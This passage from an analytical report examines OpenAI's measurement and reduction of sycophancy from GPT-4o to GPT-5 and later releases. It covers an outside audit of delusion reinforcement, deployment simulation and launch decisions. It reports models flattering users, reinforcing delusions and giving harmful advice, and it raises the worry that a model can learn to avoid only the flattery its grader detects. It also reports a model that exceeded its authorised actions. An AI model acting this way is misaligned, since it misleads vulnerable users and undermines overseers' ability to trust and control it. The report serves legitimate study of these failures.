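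OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test in April. The two measurements agree fairly well, since the everyday model's offline score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. But OpenAI did not explain the scale or publish the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell whether sycophancy fell from, say, 30% of replies to 9% or from 3% to 1%. The baseline was the GPT-4o version in service that summer, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn.

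OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by grading its answers to realistic conversations and using the grade as a reward signal. If the same grader, or a similar one, also produced the published results, they are harder to trust, because a model can learn to avoid only the flattery its grader detects. OpenAI did not explain how much the training and the published evaluation overlapped. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, argues that making obnoxious flattery subtler is a large improvement for now, but that training against one bad behaviour at a time will not work in the long run.

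OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) does not discuss sycophancy, and OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* (2026), which accompanied an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, has no section on it. Both cover related problems, including emotional reliance on ChatGPT and replies to users who show signs of delusion or mania, but a model could do well on those tests and still praise a bad business plan. The August 2026 report compares six models on emotional reliance, including two interim updates from May and June. A similar comparison for sycophancy would show whether each update had increased or reduced it.

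### An outside audit

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 without relying on OpenAI's own tests. They ran the comparison in October 2025, when paying users could choose either model. They wrote or borrowed 14 opening messages, most of which hinted at mania, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. Another language model, Kimi K2, then generated the user's later messages, playing a trusting person who could be led into delusion but was not supposed to start it.

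The researchers ran all 14 conversations with both models, once through the ChatGPT website and once through the API, the interface for software developers. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants marked eight kinds of behaviour in every reply and rated each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The table gives the average total per reply for six of these behaviours on the ChatGPT website.

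| Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 |
| Escalating the story or emotions | 1.73 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy or praise | 1.66 | 0.78 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Referring the user to outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 |

GPT-5 flattered the user about half as much as GPT-4o did. It pushed back slightly more, but that difference is within the margin of error. Reinforcement of delusions fell by 70% and escalation by 84%, both larger drops than the one in sycophancy. This suggests that the behaviours can change by different amounts, though OpenAI had also worked specifically on conversations with distressed users.

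The sycophancy result is less certain than it looks in the table. The two assistants agreed only weakly on how much praise a reply contained, with a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.68 for referrals to outside help. The researchers also used temporary chats, so they did not test the effect of memory, though Jain and colleagues found that a user's history had no significant effect on GPT 5.1.

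Results also differed between the API and the website. GPT-4o's total score for harmful behaviours was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 on the website, while GPT-5 scored 1.95 and 2.26 respectively. The website may have used a different system prompt or extra safety filters. OpenAI had also announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so GPT-5 may have written some of the replies attributed to GPT-4o.

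Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results with a mid-August run of the same 14 prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but by October it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour. The researchers see this shift as a reason for companies to be more open about changes to their models. A likely explanation is an update that OpenAI released on 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesired replies by 65–80%. It is unclear whether the API model included that update when the researchers tested it.

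### Testing before release

OpenAI's A/B tests now measure more than whether users like a model. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also estimated how often the model replied badly in sensitive conversations, but warned that the results had wide margins of error because such replies are extremely rare. If three in 10,000 replies were bad, a trial with 20,000 replies would contain six bad ones on average, but could easily contain four or nine by chance.

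A newer method tests the candidate model without exposing users to it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes it as part of the company's safety review. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from people who allow it to use their data, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. An automated grader then looks for problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested the method on four releases and found it more accurate than tests built from deliberately difficult conversations. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the outcome was known.

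OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of this kind, predicting that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of replies and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI also simulated the older GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic and compared the result with what it had written. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

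With this method, OpenAI could have run the previous week's conversations through HH in April 2025 and counted the flattering replies. However, because the older model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation, the method cannot show what happens when a new model flatters someone for 20 turns and the person responds to the flattery. The GPT-5.6 forecast also covered only disallowed content, which does not include flattery.

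There is less evidence of the promised alpha phase. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Neither was an opt-in trial for ordinary users, who are the people most likely to ask a chatbot about personal conflicts. OpenAI promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so this does not prove that it broke the promise.

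OpenAI has improved more clearly in how it communicates updates. The Decoder reported that before the April update, the company had said it wanted to explain how its models' behaviour changed over time but could not do so yet. The April release note promised a model "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, and gave users little idea of its new manner. In a February 2026 note on GPT-5.2 Instant, OpenAI told users to expect a more "measured and grounded" tone. The August 2026 update had its own safety report, which listed the tests on which the new model did worse. But the report describes the training only in general terms and does not list what OpenAI had changed since June.

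### Have behaviour problems stopped a launch?

The promise to block launches matters most when test results conflict, as they did in April 2025. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version it replaced, though better than the August version. The A/B test also showed a decline from the October version, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI launched the model anyway and said it was investigating.

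The August 2026 update brought a larger decline. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the June model, so the share that broke it roughly tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but launched the update because online tests had shown no increase in bad replies. It promised to investigate why the two results differed.

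This resembles the April decision, since OpenAI again gave more weight to favourable results from users than to a warning from another test. This time, however, it looked for harmful replies in the online test instead of counting approval, and it published the bad result. It had also built the simulated conversations to be difficult, so the 9.9% failure rate does not describe ordinary use. Still, by OpenAI's own reasoning about GPT-5.1, a small online test can easily miss an increase in replies this rare.

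In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

If the report is right, OpenAI can stop a launch when a model misbehaves, which it failed to do with HH. But a model that exceeds its authority is a different problem from one that flatters. It can do direct damage when it acts on someone's behalf, and users have little reason to enjoy the behavior. The reported evidence also came from internal tests, whereas in April OpenAI had only its testers' unease to weigh against good metrics. The GPT-6.1 case therefore does not show whether OpenAI would now block a popular model because experienced staff thought its manner was wrong. That promise is the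 most relevant to the April failure, but outsiders cannot easily check it because testers' opinions and launch discussions are private.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues recount that users complained the new model had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with the old one. Altman soon announced that paying users could have GPT-4o back. He wrote on X that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them. In October he promised a version of ChatGPT with more of the behavior people had liked in GPT-4o, for those who wanted it.

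These users wanted back a model that was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement on OpenAI's own offline test. They may have valued its warmth, writing or familiarity, and some may have disliked the flattery or not noticed it. Like the people who mocked HH in April, they were a self-selected group, so their complaints do not show that most users preferred GPT-4o. They do show that a company can face pressure to restore an agreeable manner as well as to remove it.

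OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that most users had moved to GPT-5.2. Some users protested again. Four days later the company also shut down the API version that had been updated to match the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, though developers could still use three dated versions from 2024. Outside researchers can therefore no longer test the last version that ChatGPT users had.

### Lower scores without a diagnosis

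A developer can reduce sycophancy without knowing what caused it. A reward signal that penalises flattery could lower the rate whichever change had raised it, as could the replacement system prompt of 27 April. But the signal could lose its influence in a later bundle of changes, as OpenAI believes its primary reward signal did in April.

The improvement in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is hard to attribute to any one change because the models differ in many ways. OpenAI said it had post-trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and the sycophancy reward probably helped. But the system card gives no score for a GPT-5 trained without that reward, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from it.

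OpenAI also continued to use user preferences. GPT-5 used a router, a component that chooses which model answers each message, and OpenAI trained it partly on how often users preferred particular replies. The router only chooses between existing models, so this is not the same as rewarding a model for flattery. But the router could still favour the more flattering of two models if users liked its replies better.

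Deployment simulation could help OpenAI find which change caused a behaviour if it were applied to models trained with one change left out. OpenAI's published forecasts compare whole releases, so they can show a jump in some behaviour but not which change caused it. The goblin investigation is better evidence that OpenAI has improved at tracing a trait to its cause, because it compared the scores that individual reward signals gave to replies.

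In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had withdrawn the April GPT-4o update "and also adjusted the system prompt for the model that remained in production". The restored March model therefore seems to have run with different instructions than before the update. If so, some of the improvement that users noticed after the rollback may have come from the new instructions rather than the return to the older model.
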